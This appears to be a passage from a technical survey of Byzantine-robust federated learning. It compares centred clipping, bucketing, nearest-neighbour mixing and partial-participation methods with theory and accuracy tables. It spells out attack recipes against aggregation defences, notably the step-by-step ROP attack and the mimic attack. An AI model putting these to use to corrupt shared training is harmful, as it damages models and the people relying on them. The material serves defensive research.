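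Centred clipping keeps every vector, which helps when honest gradients are unusual. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before, with 16 workers and no attackers. The median and the geometric median reached at most 75 percent accuracy, because the model learned only the two most common digits. Centred clipping did not have this problem. The server's work also grows in proportion to n, rather than n² as it does for Krum.

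### The guarantee and the constant of 4,000

For a Byzantine fraction of up to 10 percent, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that centred clipping can bring the expected squared distance between the aggregate and the honest average down to

4,000 · δ · ρ²

where ρ² is the limit on the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. For δ = 0.1 this allows an error of 20ρ. The vector of an honest worker picked at random would typically be only about 0.7ρ from the average, so the guaranteed result is 28 times worse than trusting one honest worker.

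No rule's robustness coefficient can be lower than f/(n − 2f), a limit that *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) also cites. With a tenth of the workers Byzantine, this limit corresponds to an error of about 0.35 honest standard deviations. The guarantee for centred clipping allows an error of about 28, 80 times as much.

More than nine tenths of the constant 4,000 comes from the error in the rough centre that the proof uses. To find this centre, the server randomly splits the workers into two groups and clips the larger group's vectors repeatedly. The squared error of the rough centre may be as large as 154ρ². The server then clips the smaller group's vectors once around it. If the server already has a centre that is within about ρ of the true mean and independent of the current honest vectors, one clipping step gives a squared error of at most 30δρ².

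Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants, and they expect the simpler procedure without the split to have a similar guarantee. In practice they use a single clipping step centred on the previous aggregate. For an arbitrary centre, the theory requires hundreds of steps, because at δ = 0.1 each step reduces the squared error left over from the starting point by only 3 percent.

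### Results under ALIE and IPM, and the choice of τ

Karimireddy and colleagues published their results as curves, but Özfatura and colleagues later used a very similar set-up and gave figures. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. With τ = 1, accuracy was:

| β | ALIE | IPM, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.9% | 68.3% |
| 0.9 | 80.1% | 86.3% |
| 0.99 | 84.6% | 85.8% |

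Centred clipping thus depends on worker momentum to resist ALIE. With β = 0.99, ALIE had little effect until there were many more attackers. Accuracy fell to 56.7 percent with ten Byzantine workers and 40.0 percent with 12. Karimireddy and colleagues' ALIE curves stay close to those of a run without attackers. Together, these results suggest that the curves show runs with five attackers, as their main text states, rather than the 11 given in their appendix.

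The two groups disagree about how carefully the operator has to choose τ. Karimireddy and colleagues found similar accuracy with τ at 0.1, 10 and 1,000, but they switched momentum off for this test. Özfatura and colleagues found that training was more likely to diverge when τ was 10 or more, so they used 0.1 and 1. At τ = 0.1 and β = 0.99, training on CIFAR-10 failed when workers had unequal data, even without attackers.

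A small radius makes the aggregate slow to respond, because it can move by at most τ per round. If honest vectors lie 10τ from the centre, the aggregate covers only about a tenth of the distance to their average per round. This is like adding a second running average with β = 0.9 to the one each worker already keeps.

In the proof, the clipping radius τ is proportional to the honest spread ρ, so it should shrink as momentum reduces that spread. Karimireddy and colleagues set τ to 100(1 − β) by default, which gives τ = 1 for β = 0.99. This reduces the radius 100-fold, while the spread shrinks only 14-fold. Özfatura and colleagues' tests with τ = 1 and β = 0.99 match this default.

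### A predictable centre and no check on direction

Özfatura and colleagues identified two weaknesses in centred clipping. The first is that an attacker can work out the centre. Every worker receives the model in each round, and the change between two rounds equals the learning rate times the aggregate. A Byzantine worker that knows or guesses the learning rate can divide the change by it to get the aggregate, which is the centre for the next round.

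Earlier attacks did not use this information. ALIE adds its bias to the current honest average, so its difference from the centre has two parts:

(honest average − centre) + bias

Clipping this difference shortens both parts by the same factor. Some of the permitted length τ then pulls the aggregate towards the honest average, which helps the defender. An attacker who adds the bias to the centre instead can use all of τ for harm. Özfatura and colleagues argue that centred clipping's good results under ALIE and IPM relied on this mismatch and gave "a false sense of security".

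The second weakness is that clipping depends only on a vector's distance from the centre. The server leaves any vector within τ of the centre unchanged. If a vector is further away, the server shortens its difference from the centre but keeps the direction of that difference. The attacker can therefore choose the most harmful direction without having its vector clipped more.

### Relocated orthogonal perturbation

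Their attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP), uses both weaknesses. In its default form, the attacker does the following in each round:

1. It calculates the previous aggregate and mixes it with the current honest average, in a ratio of nine to one, to get a reference vector.
2. It takes a vector with a one in every coordinate and removes the part that lies along the reference vector. What remains is at right angles to the reference vector.
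3. It scales this remainder to length 1 and adds it to the previous aggregate. All the Byzantine workers send the result.

The bias stays consistent because the attacker starts from the same vector of ones each time, and because momentum makes the reference vector change slowly. The bias is also spread evenly across the parameters, so in ResNet-20 a bias of length 1 typically changes each parameter by only about 0.002.

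ROP's vectors would be hard to detect by their angle to the clipping centre, which is the previous aggregate. With τ = 1 and β = 0.9, the cosine of that angle averaged 0.44 for the false vector and 0.07 for the honest average. A filter that flagged vectors pointing away from the previous aggregate would have been more likely to flag honest workers than attackers.

Özfatura and colleagues varied the parts of the attack separately. The next table shows the accuracy of centred clipping on CIFAR-10 with equal data and β = 0.9.

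| Version of ROP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default | 46.2% |
| Bias added to the honest average | 63.6% |
| Bias added halfway between the honest average and the centre | 57.8% |
| Bias pointing straight against the reference vector | 68.3% |
| Reference vector without the honest average | 40.1% |

A steady bias at right angles to the reference vector did considerable harm, and moving the bias to the centre made the attack much stronger. Pushing straight against the reference vector was less effective, probably because it mainly shortens the aggregate and the push reverses if the aggregate does. The last row matters most for security because that version uses only the model updates that the server sends to everyone, so the attacker doesn't need to know honest workers' gradients or even have a sample of similar data.

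### How a poisoned aggregate becomes the next centre

Suppose the Byzantine worker in the two-dimensional example uses this last version of ROP. It sends (1, 1), which differs from the centre by (0, 1) and passes unclipped. The new aggregate is (1.18, 0.12). The error in this one round is about the same as under the crude attack, but the new aggregate is now the centre to which the attacker adds its next bias.

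A simplified calculation shows how far this can go. Assume that the honest average stays fixed, that honest vectors lie a distance R from the centre, with R larger than τ, and that their noise is at right angles to the attack. Let D be the distance that the centre has already moved in the attacker's direction. In each round the Byzantine workers push it forward by δτ, while the honest workers pull it back by about (1 − δ)τD/R, so

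next D = D + δτ − (1 − δ) · τD/R

For δ = 0.2 and τ = R/10, the centre moves as follows:

| Rounds | Distance moved by the centre |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02R |
| 10 | 0.14R |
| 50 | 0.25R |

The drift stops at δR/(1 − δ), or 0.25R. If the server could always clip around the honest average, the attack would shift each update by only 0.02R, so clipping around the remembered centre makes the attack about 12 times as strong. A smaller τ does not lower the limit, because it weakens the honest workers' pull as much as the attacker's push.

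If τ is larger than R, the server leaves honest vectors unclipped and the drift stops at δτ/(1 − δ). This limit depends on τ, not on the spread of the honest vectors, so adding momentum without reducing τ does not help further.

Özfatura and colleagues' results broadly fit this calculation. Without momentum, the spread among honest workers is large, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ROP was almost the same for the two radii, at 20.3 percent for τ = 0.1 and 22.8 percent for τ = 1. With β = 0.99, the spread is much smaller, and accuracy was 64.8 percent for τ = 0.1 and 48.9 percent for τ = 1.

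### Tests on four image datasets

The main experiments had 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and each figure is the average of five runs. Özfatura and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale images of clothes. In the tests with unequal data, they gave each worker a random mixture of classes. The table shows accuracy with β = 0.99 and, for centred clipping, τ = 1.

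| Dataset | Centred clipping, ALIE | Centred clipping, IPM | Centred clipping, ROP | Trimmed mean, ROP | Geometric median, ROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unequal | 98.7% | 99.0% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, equal | 90.7% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, unequal | 87.3% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 84.5% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10, equal | 84.6% | 85.8% | 48.9% | 65.9% | 52.6% |
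| CIFAR-10, unequal | 60.8% | 83.8% | 26.4% | 49.3% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-100, equal | 59.0% | 61.0% | 19.2% | 35.2% | 21.2% |

On the harder datasets, ROP did far more damage to centred clipping than ALIE or IPM did. The trimmed mean, which ALIE defeats easily when workers send plain gradients, withstood ROP better than centred clipping did. But the trimmed mean still lost a lot of accuracy, so ROP also works against filters that have no centre.

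ROP also works with few attackers. The next table shows centred clipping's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with equal data and the same settings.

| Byzantine workers out of 25 | ROP | ALIE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 79.6% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 65.9% | 85.9% |
| 5 | 48.9% | 84.6% |
| 8 | 40.3% | 75.2% |
| 12 | 25.0% | 40.0% |

In larger systems of 50 or 100 workers, a fifth of them Byzantine, ALIE slightly outperformed ROP against the trimmed mean in some settings. ALIE adjusts its shift to the spread among honest workers, while ROP's bias has a default length of 1 regardless of the spread. Increasing that length to 10 or 100 made ROP stronger against the trimmed mean but made no difference against centred clipping, which shortens the bias to τ.

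### Whether ROP contradicts the momentum theorem

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the error under worker momentum tends to zero as training gets longer, but their proof for centred clipping limits attackers to 10 percent of workers, and most of the ROP tests exceed that limit. In the tests within the limit, which had one or two attackers out of 25 workers, ROP had a small to moderate effect at β = 0.99.

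The theorem's bound is so loose here that even a much worse result would have satisfied it. With c = 4,000, two Byzantine workers out of 25 and the 6,250 rounds of these runs, the printed bound on the average squared gradient is at least 112σ², where σ² is the total variance of a single worker's gradient. Reducing the bound to σ² would take about 80 million rounds.

The tests also used a simpler algorithm than the one in the proof. A single clipping step has a guarantee only if the centre is already close to the honest average, and ROP works by moving the centre away. The proof also requires the centre to be independent of the current honest vectors, but with worker momentum, the previous aggregate and the current vectors share many past gradients.

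ROP therefore exploits the theorem's large constants and the gap between the algorithm in the proof and the one in use, but it does not disprove convergence. Under ROP, more momentum raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with equal data from 22.8 percent at β = 0 to 48.9 percent at β = 0.99, as the theory would suggest. That accuracy is still low, and the experiments did not test whether much longer training, with β closer to 1 and a smaller τ, would remove the rest of the error. In the simplified calculation it would, because both limits on the drift shrink as R and τ decrease.

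### Sequential clipping

Özfatura and colleagues proposed sequential centred clipping, a repair that makes the centre harder to predict. The server sorts the workers by the angle between their vectors and the previous aggregate, and divides the sorted list into three clusters. It forms small groups by drawing one worker at random from each cluster, which gives nine groups for 25 workers. For each group in turn, it averages the vectors and clips the average around the current centre. The result becomes the centre for the next group, and the last group's result is the round's aggregate.

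An attacker can still calculate the first centre, but the later ones depend on the random grouping. Sorting by angle also helps spread attackers across groups. Identical false vectors have the same angle, so they tend to end up in the same cluster, and the server draws only one worker from each cluster for each group.

With β = 0.9, sequential clipping brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to its attack-free level, for both equal and unequal data. It also improved results under the other attacks, including in runs without momentum. A variant with a second round of clipping matched the attack-free accuracy under ROP at every β tested, but did no better than ordinary centred clipping under the other attacks.

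Özfatura and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes weaker when Byzantine workers are spread over several clusters, since a group can then contain more than one of them. They saw this mainly under ALIE, and recommend β = 0.9 to keep the honest vectors close together. An attacker could also cause this spread deliberately by sending vectors at different angles.

Another drawback of the published algorithm is that the server uses the last group's average unchanged if it lies within τ of the current centre, so the update then comes from at most three workers. This loses most of the noise reduction from having 25 workers, and a single Byzantine worker in the last group would have at least a third of the influence on the update. The claim of "complete robustness against ROP" covers only an attack designed for the old method, and the paper does not test one redesigned for the new method.

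### Later attacks and tests, 2024 to 2026

The same research group then looked for an attack that works against many defences at once. *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024) combines two kinds of bias. To exploit filters that measure total distance, the attacker uses a network-pruning method to find the parameters most sensitive to change and manipulates those strongly. It also adds a slowly accumulating bias, which exploits filters that check each coordinate.

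The attack was tested on eight defences, including centred clipping, with workers sending momentum. It lowered accuracy by up to 55 percent when workers had equal data, and could make training diverge when their data differed. The attackers did not need to know which defence the server used, and were about as effective using only their own gradients.

Attackers can also use several methods in the same round. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), which counts ROP among state-of-the-art attacks, considers Byzantine workers that split into groups with different aims. An aggregation rule that withstands one group may fail against another.

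Some recent tests of centred clipping used much weaker attackers. In Argyrou and colleagues' fire-detection system, one worker in five multiplied its gradient by 1 − α. For α above 0.5, the false gradient always lay within τ of the centre, so the server never clipped it. Balanced accuracy at α = 0.5 was 95.3 percent, almost the same as with Krum or SafeguardSGD. The attacker did not adapt to the defence, so the test confirms that small biases pass through the filter but does not show how much harm an adaptive attacker could do.

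The 2026 tests in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* used a more adaptive attack, but against the geometric median rather than centred clipping. In each coordinate, the attacker shifts the honest workers' average momentum by a multiple of its standard deviation, as in ALIE, but chooses the sign that opposes the average, as in IPM.

Other researchers still rely on a shared reference point. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) studies workers whose updates include random noise to protect their owners' privacy. The server's momentum gives all the workers a common reference point, which pulls their updates together and makes them easier to filter. Without it, centred clipping lost more than 30 points of accuracy on MNIST in the worst cases, which included an attack that reverses updates and one that copies an honest worker. The reference point clearly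 helps against the added noise, but it is built from past updates, like the centre that ROP exploits, so an attacker who can calculate it may be able to exploit it in the same way.

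## Workers with different data or changing membership

Running sums and worker momentum can expose a steady bias only if the honest workers have similar data. An honest hospital with an unusual mix of patients sends gradients that deviate in the same direction every round, and averaging over time does not reduce that deviation.

### How a running sum can remove the wrong workers

Suppose five workers train a model with a single parameter x. For the data of workers 1 and 2, the best x is −1, and their gradient is x + 1. For the data of workers 3 and 4, the best x is 1, and their gradient is x − 1. The best x for all four together is 0. Worker 5 is Byzantine and copies what worker 1 sends. Every honest gradient also contains noise with a standard deviation of 1.

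In a single round the two groups differ by 2 on average, which is hard to tell from noise. After 100 rounds their sums differ by 200, and noise typically changes that difference by only about 14. A server running SafeguardSGD therefore treats workers 1, 2 and 5 as the majority and removes workers 3 and 4, so the attacker stays and the model settles at −1.

Worker momentum does no better here, and a longer memory makes the error more certain. With β = 0.99, the noise shrinks to 0.07 but the groups still differ by 2, so the median is almost exactly x + 1 in every round.

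### The error that heterogeneity leaves

Let fᵢ be the loss on worker i's own data and f the average of these losses over the honest workers. The usual measure of heterogeneity is a number ζ such that, for every x,

average over honest workers of ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ²

σ measures how much one worker's gradients vary from batch to batch, and ζ measures how much the expected gradients differ between workers. In the example, ζ is 1.

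In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove that for any algorithm there are problems on which its expected excess loss is at least of the order of

δζ²/μ

where μ is again the curvature. The lower bound for methods without memory has the same form, with σ in place of ζ. But the new bound also applies to servers that keep a complete record of every worker, receive gradients without noise and train for ever.

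A server cannot distinguish an honest worker with rare, valuable data from an attacker who pretends to have such data. For example, suppose a server has five workers and is told that at most one of them is Byzantine. Workers 1 to 3 send the gradient x, worker 4 sends x + 4 and worker 5 sends x − 4.

- If worker 5 is Byzantine, the honest gradients average x + 1 and the best x is −1.
- If worker 4 is Byzantine, they average x − 1 and the best x is 1.

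Each worker sends the same values under the same name in both cases, so the records are identical. Whatever x the server chooses, it is at least 1 away from the optimum in one of the two cases, which means an excess loss of at least 0.5. Here ζ² is 3, because the honest gradients differ from their average by 1, 1, 1 and 3. With n − 2f workers in the middle and f on either side, the same argument gives a minimum of

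ζ²/(2μ) · f/(n − 2f)

A server with its own copy of all the training data could check the gradients and escape this limit, but federated learning exists to avoid collecting the data.

Another way out is a model with enough parameters to fit every worker's data at once. All honest gradients are then zero at the same point, and a different bound on heterogeneity becomes plausible:

average over honest workers of ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ B² · ‖∇f(x)‖²

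Under this assumption, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error tends to zero if B² is below 1/(60cδ), where c is the constant in the filter's guarantee. They also found that B² fell as they widened their network. But the constants they could prove make the condition very strict. If the filter is centred clipping, for which c is 4,000, and a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, B² would have to be below 1/24,000, so the honest gradients would have to be nearly identical.

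### The mimic attack

Worker 5 in the first example was carrying out a mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed to exploit heterogeneity. All the Byzantine workers copy one honest worker, so its data count several times over. To choose a target, the attacker does the following:

1. For roughly one pass through the data, it watches the honest workers' vectors and estimates the direction in which they vary most.
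2. In each later round, it finds the honest worker whose vector lies furthest along that direction.
3. All the Byzantine workers send a copy of that vector.

The direction stays the same, so the bias does too. The server could easily notice exact copies, but it could not tell which worker sent the original, and the attacker could disguise the copies with a little noise.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST without momentum, using 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. They sorted the images by digit before dividing them, so each honest worker saw only one or two digits. Another test had no attacker, but some digits were up to 500 times as common as others. The table gives the accuracy in both tests, with and without their remedy, bucketing.

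| Rule | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing | No attack, rare digits | No attack, rare digits, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 92.7% | 92.7% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 37.3% | 53.2% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Median | 64.3% | 78.6% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 78.9% | 91.2% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 91.5% | 92.6% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The mimic attack barely affects the plain average, because five copies among 25 vectors shift it only slightly. Most of the damage comes from the filters themselves, which are designed to find a typical worker, although there isn't one when the workers' data differ. When the workers had similar data, every rule kept accuracy above 90 percent under this attack.

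### Bucketing

Bucketing mixes the workers' vectors before the filter sees them:

1. The server puts the n vectors in random order.
2. It divides them into buckets of s vectors each, usually two.
3. It averages the vectors in each bucket.
4. It applies an ordinary filter, such as the median, to the averages.

Averaging s honest vectors divides their variance by s, whether the variance comes from noise or from differences between workers' data. However, one Byzantine vector spoils the average of its whole bucket, so the Byzantine fraction can grow by up to a factor of s. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, buckets of two give 13 averages, of which the attacker can spoil five. Buckets of three give nine averages, so the attacker could spoil a majority.

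Karimireddy and colleagues also tested ALIE, with z at about 0.25, and IPM, with ε = 0.1, on the same unequal data. In their plotted results, both attacks were much stronger than with similar data, and worker momentum alone did not stop them. Adding buckets of two improved almost every filter. Centred clipping came close to the accuracy of an undisturbed run, and they strongly recommended it for federated learning. They did not test ROP, the attack designed against centred clipping.

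### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, object that random buckets make the result depend on luck, since an unfavourable shuffle can spread the attackers over many buckets. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), is deterministic:

1. For each vector, the server finds the n − f vectors closest to it, counting the vector itself.
2. It replaces the vector with the average of those n − f vectors.
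3. It applies an ordinary filter to the n mixed vectors.

Every average contains at least n − 2f honest vectors, and a distant false vector enters few averages besides the Byzantine workers' own. The search compares every pair of vectors, so it takes about as much computation as Krum.

The next table shows what the server gets at x = 0 in the first example, ignoring noise. The correct gradient is 0. The bucketing figures are averages over all possible shuffles.

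| Filter | Attacker copies worker 1 | Attacker sends an enormous positive value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2 | Enormous |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Buckets of two, then median | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| NNM, then median | 0.5 | 0 |

NNM removes the crude attack completely because no honest worker's neighbour list includes the false value. Bucketing does better on average against the mimic attack, although its result in a single round is either 0 or 1.

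Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and very unequal data. The workers sent momentum with β = 0.9, and the attackers searched for the most harmful versions of ALIE and IPM. The figures are the highest accuracies reached during training, averaged over five runs. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0 percent.

| Rule | ALIE, rule alone | ALIE, bucketing | ALIE, NNM | IPM, rule alone | IPM, bucketing | IPM, NNM |
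|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 44.8% | 78.3% | 10.3% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 68.7% | 55.9% | 80.5% | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 76.2% | 55.9% | 79.0% | 70.0% | 42.8% | 79.9% |
| Geometric median | 92.0% | 39.8% | 81.3% | 65.6% | 44.7% | 75.3% |

Under ALIE, bucketing made three of the four rules worse. Grouping 17 workers in pairs gives nine buckets, and four attackers can spoil 44 percent of them. Having only nine buckets also explains why the median and the trimmed mean have identical results after bucketing, since discarding the four largest and four smallest of nine values leaves only the median. Results also varied widely between runs, and the median with bucketing had a standard deviation of 21 points under IPM.

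NNM was more consistent. Its lowest accuracy across all the attacks, which also included sign flipping, wrong labels and the mimic attack, was 70.1 percent, with Krum under IPM. Under the mimic attack it reached 96 to 98 percent with every rule. But a loss of around 20 points under ALIE and IPM is large for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, with two Byzantine workers and moderately unequal data, ALIE kept the accuracy of the median and the geometric median close to 10 percent after bucketing, while NNM did far better.

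Allouah and colleagues prove that adding NNM to a filter with a robustness coefficient of κ (its worst squared error relative to the honest variance) gives a new coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

For a small Byzantine fraction, this is of order f/n, which is the best possible. But the constant is so large that the formula guarantees an improvement only if fewer than one worker in nine is Byzantine. In the tests, nearly one worker in four was Byzantine, so the theory does not guarantee the improvement seen there.

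### Which errors disappear with more rounds

When workers have different data, the choice of filter affects where training ends as well as how long it takes. For worker momentum and a filter with constant c, Karimireddy and colleagues bound the average squared gradient by a sum of terms of the following sizes, where L is the limit on the curvature and Δ the excess loss at the start:

| Source of error | Order of the term | Effect of more rounds |
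|---|---|---|
| Starting point | LΔ/T | Vanishes |
| Honest workers' noise | σ√(LΔ/(nT)) | Vanishes |
| False vectors hidden in the noise | σ√(cδLΔ/T) | Vanishes |
| False vectors hidden in the heterogeneity | cδζ² | Stays |

Memory is what makes the third term vanish.

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, asked how far anyone could improve these terms. They prove lower bounds for the permanent error and for the number of gradients that each worker has to compute. The length of the gradient cannot in general fall below the order of √(cδ) · ζ. To get within ε of that level on a loss with many valleys, each worker needs at least on the order of

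LΔ · ( cδσ²/ε⁴ + σ²/((n − f)ε⁴) + 1/ε² )

gradients. When noise dominates, halving ε therefore takes 16 times as much computation. The bound for worker momentum already had these terms, plus some extra ones. Shi and colleagues removed the extras with a new method, apart from logarithmic factors, so little room remains for a faster algorithm of this kind. For losses with a single, well-curved minimum, their upper bounds still exceed the lower ones by powers of L/μ.

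A simpler derivation of the permanent error comes from Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*. They assume that workers compute gradients without noise, and combine both measures of heterogeneity, so that the variance of the honest gradients is at most ζ² + B²‖∇f(x)‖². A filter's squared error is at most κ times that variance. The server therefore has a gradient with a squared error of at most

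κζ² + κB² · ‖∇f(x)‖²

Mathematicians had already studied gradient descent with inexact gradients of this form, and the attackers play no further part in the proof. With a learning rate γ, the excess loss after T rounds is at most

(1 − γμ(1 − κB²))ᵀ · Δ + κζ²/(μ(1 − κB²))

The first term shrinks exponentially, but the second is permanent. The proof requires κB² < 1. No method can give a useful guarantee once δ exceeds 1/(2 + B²), which is 1/2 when B = 0 and 1/5 when B² = 3.

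Keeping records of individual workers does not improve this result. Gaucher and colleagues point out that a server needs workers' identities to reach the best possible error when gradients are noisy, but not when they are exact. Memory therefore helps with noise, but handling heterogeneity requires a better filter.

They also give a method whose number of rounds grows with √(L/μ) instead of L/μ, so it needs about 100 times fewer rounds if L/μ is 10,000. But it tolerates fewer attackers. In the worst case, B² is about as large as L/μ, and the tolerated Byzantine fraction is on the order of (μ/L)^1.5, compared with μ/L for ordinary gradient descent.

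Since κ multiplies the permanent error, its exact value matters. The example with gradients of 0, 0, 0, 4 and −4 shows what can go wrong with Multi-Krum when it averages the n − f vectors with the lowest scores. If the attacker sends 3.99 instead of 4, Multi-Krum discards the honest −4 and averages the rest to about 1. The honest average is −1, so the error is 2, twice what a server that simply answered 0 would have made. Bareilles and colleagues use this arrangement to prove that Multi-Krum's coefficient is at least 4f/(n − 2f) if n exceeds 3f, four times the minimum for any rule. Their bounds give the following ranges for 25 workers:

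| Byzantine workers | Minimum for any rule | Multi-Krum | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.17 to 1.8 | 1.0 to 6.1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.3 to 4.4 | 1.5 to 7.8 |

Krum's coefficient is at least 1 even with a single attacker because Krum returns only one worker's vector. The range for Multi-Krum is too wide to show whether its permanent error shrinks in proportion to the Byzantine fraction.

Compressing messages need not increase the permanent error. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) has workers send compressed changes in their momentum, which the server adds to its stored copy of each worker's momentum. The permanent error is of order κζ², compared with (κ + √κ)ζ² for an earlier compressed method. But every worker has to send its change in every round, or the server's copy goes out of date.

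### When only some workers take part

A server that trains on phones usually contacts only a random sample of them in each round, and the sample can contain more Byzantine workers than honest ones. Suppose five of 25 workers are Byzantine and each worker has a 10 percent chance of taking part in a round. Byzantine workers then outnumber honest ones in about 7 percent of rounds. If each worker's chance of taking part is 50 percent, this happens in about one of every 2,200 rounds. No filter that uses only the sampled vectors can protect the model in such a round, and a single enormous vector can ruin it.

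Larger samples make this less likely. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) derives how many workers the server must sample to keep the Byzantine workers among them below a set limit with high probability. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada object that the required samples are too large to save much communication, and that the method is vulnerable to ALIE because it uses plain gradients.

*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) limits the damage from Byzantine workers by clipping. Each worker sends the change in its gradient since the previous round, and the server clips these changes. Honest workers' changes are small if the model has moved only a little, so a tight clipping limit alters them little, and even a Byzantine majority can add only a limited error. The original method needs large batches or occasional passes through all of a worker's data.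 *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) includes an analysis that does not require full passes.

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, have the server fill the gaps from memory. Their method, DeMoA, stores one momentum vector for every worker. If each worker takes part with probability p, the stored vectors change as follows:

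- mᵢ(t) = (1 − αp) · mᵢ(t − 1) + α · gᵢ(t) if worker i takes part,
- mᵢ(t) = (1 − αp) · mᵢ(t − 1) if it does not.

The server then filters all n stored vectors, so the Byzantine fraction among them is always δ. With α = p = 0.1, every stored vector shrinks by 1 percent per round, and about once in ten rounds the worker adds a tenth of a new gradient. These effects balance on average, so if the gradient is steady, the stored vector matches it on average.

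Random participation adds its own noise, however. At these settings, a stored vector typically differs from a steady gradient by 21 percent of its length, which gives attackers some room to hide even if all workers have the same data. This is reflected in the condition for the convergence theorem:

δ < 1/(60c · (B² + α(1 − p)))

For c = 10 and B = 0, fewer than 2 percent of the workers may be Byzantine. A smaller α relaxes this condition but makes the stored vectors older. If the condition holds, the permanent error is of order cδζ², the same as when all workers take part. The main error terms that vanish during training depend on pT rather than T, so with p = 0.1 training takes about ten times as many rounds, though each worker does roughly the same amount of work.

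Otsuka and colleagues tested DeMoA with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, a setting far outside the condition. They used centred clipping against ALIE, IPM, the mimic attack and two simpler attacks. On CIFAR-10 with p = 0.1, methods that filtered only the sampled vectors collapsed during the first pass through the data. DeMoA continued to train and had the highest final accuracy in most settings, but it performed poorly with some other filters.

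They did not test an attack designed for stored momentum. Such an attack could exploit the server's continued use of a false vector for many rounds after the worker sends it. Storage is also an obstacle, since the server would need about 40 terabytes for a million phones and a model with ten million parameters.

### Workers that change sides or names

A stored history can also mislead the server when a worker changes from Byzantine to honest, for example after a repair. Dorfman and colleagues compare how much history the defences use in a run of 10,000 rounds. ByzantineSGD uses every round, SafeguardSGD uses windows on the order of 300 rounds, and worker momentum with the theoretically best β averages over about 100. They also describe an attack on worker momentum that can bias all the workers' averages at once by changing which workers are Byzantine about √T times in T rounds.

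They also trained on MNIST with 17 workers, eight of them Byzantine, and chose a new random set of Byzantine workers every K rounds. The attackers reversed their gradients, and the server used a trimmed mean. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed at K = 100, but β = 0.9 still worked at K = 20. On average, only about five of the 17 workers are honest both before and after a change. With β = 0.99, a worker that becomes honest still carries 37 percent of its old momentum 100 rounds later.

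Dorfman and colleagues' own method, which draws a random batch size in each round, was equally accurate at every K from 5 upwards because it keeps nothing from earlier rounds. They add a safety check for changes in the middle of a round. If the filtered results for the two larger batches differ by more than noise from honest workers could explain, the server uses only the result from single gradients. In theory, this version can withstand on the order of √T rounds with such changes without converging more slowly. The proof assumes that all workers have similar data and that the noise is bounded.

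An attacker who can rejoin under a new name makes the server's records of its past gradients useless. In Allen-Zhu and colleagues' test, SafeguardSGD took up to 150 rounds to remove the ALIE workers. If each worker had registered again immediately after being removed, the server's sums for it would have restarted at zero, and it could have kept attacking for almost the whole run.

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) proposes a defence for training projects that anyone can join. A newcomer must compute gradients for a trial period before its results count, so an attacker cannot maintain more identities than its computers can support. The trial also gives the model time to recover from the last attack. When nearly half the participants were Byzantine, a trial lasting 10 percent of the run was more than three times as long as the slowest recovery. When about a fifth were Byzantine,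 1 percent of the run was long enough for the model to recover.

Without such a barrier, an attacker can register many false workers, known as Sybils, and become the majority. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested this with ten honest hospitals and up to 15 Sybils. It measured the model by its AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A defence based on the median length of the updates failed once there were 15 Sybils, with an AUC of 0.435.

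A defence that compared the workers' update histories did much better at first. The Sybils' histories were identical, so it gave them no weight, and the AUC stayed at 0.888 even when Sybils were the majority. But when each Sybil added its own random noise, their histories became less alike than those of the honest hospitals, which share the same clinical patterns, so the defence penalised the hospitals instead. The study's remedy is to verify each participant's identity before it can join. This keeps out invented hospitals but does not stop a real one from sending false updates.
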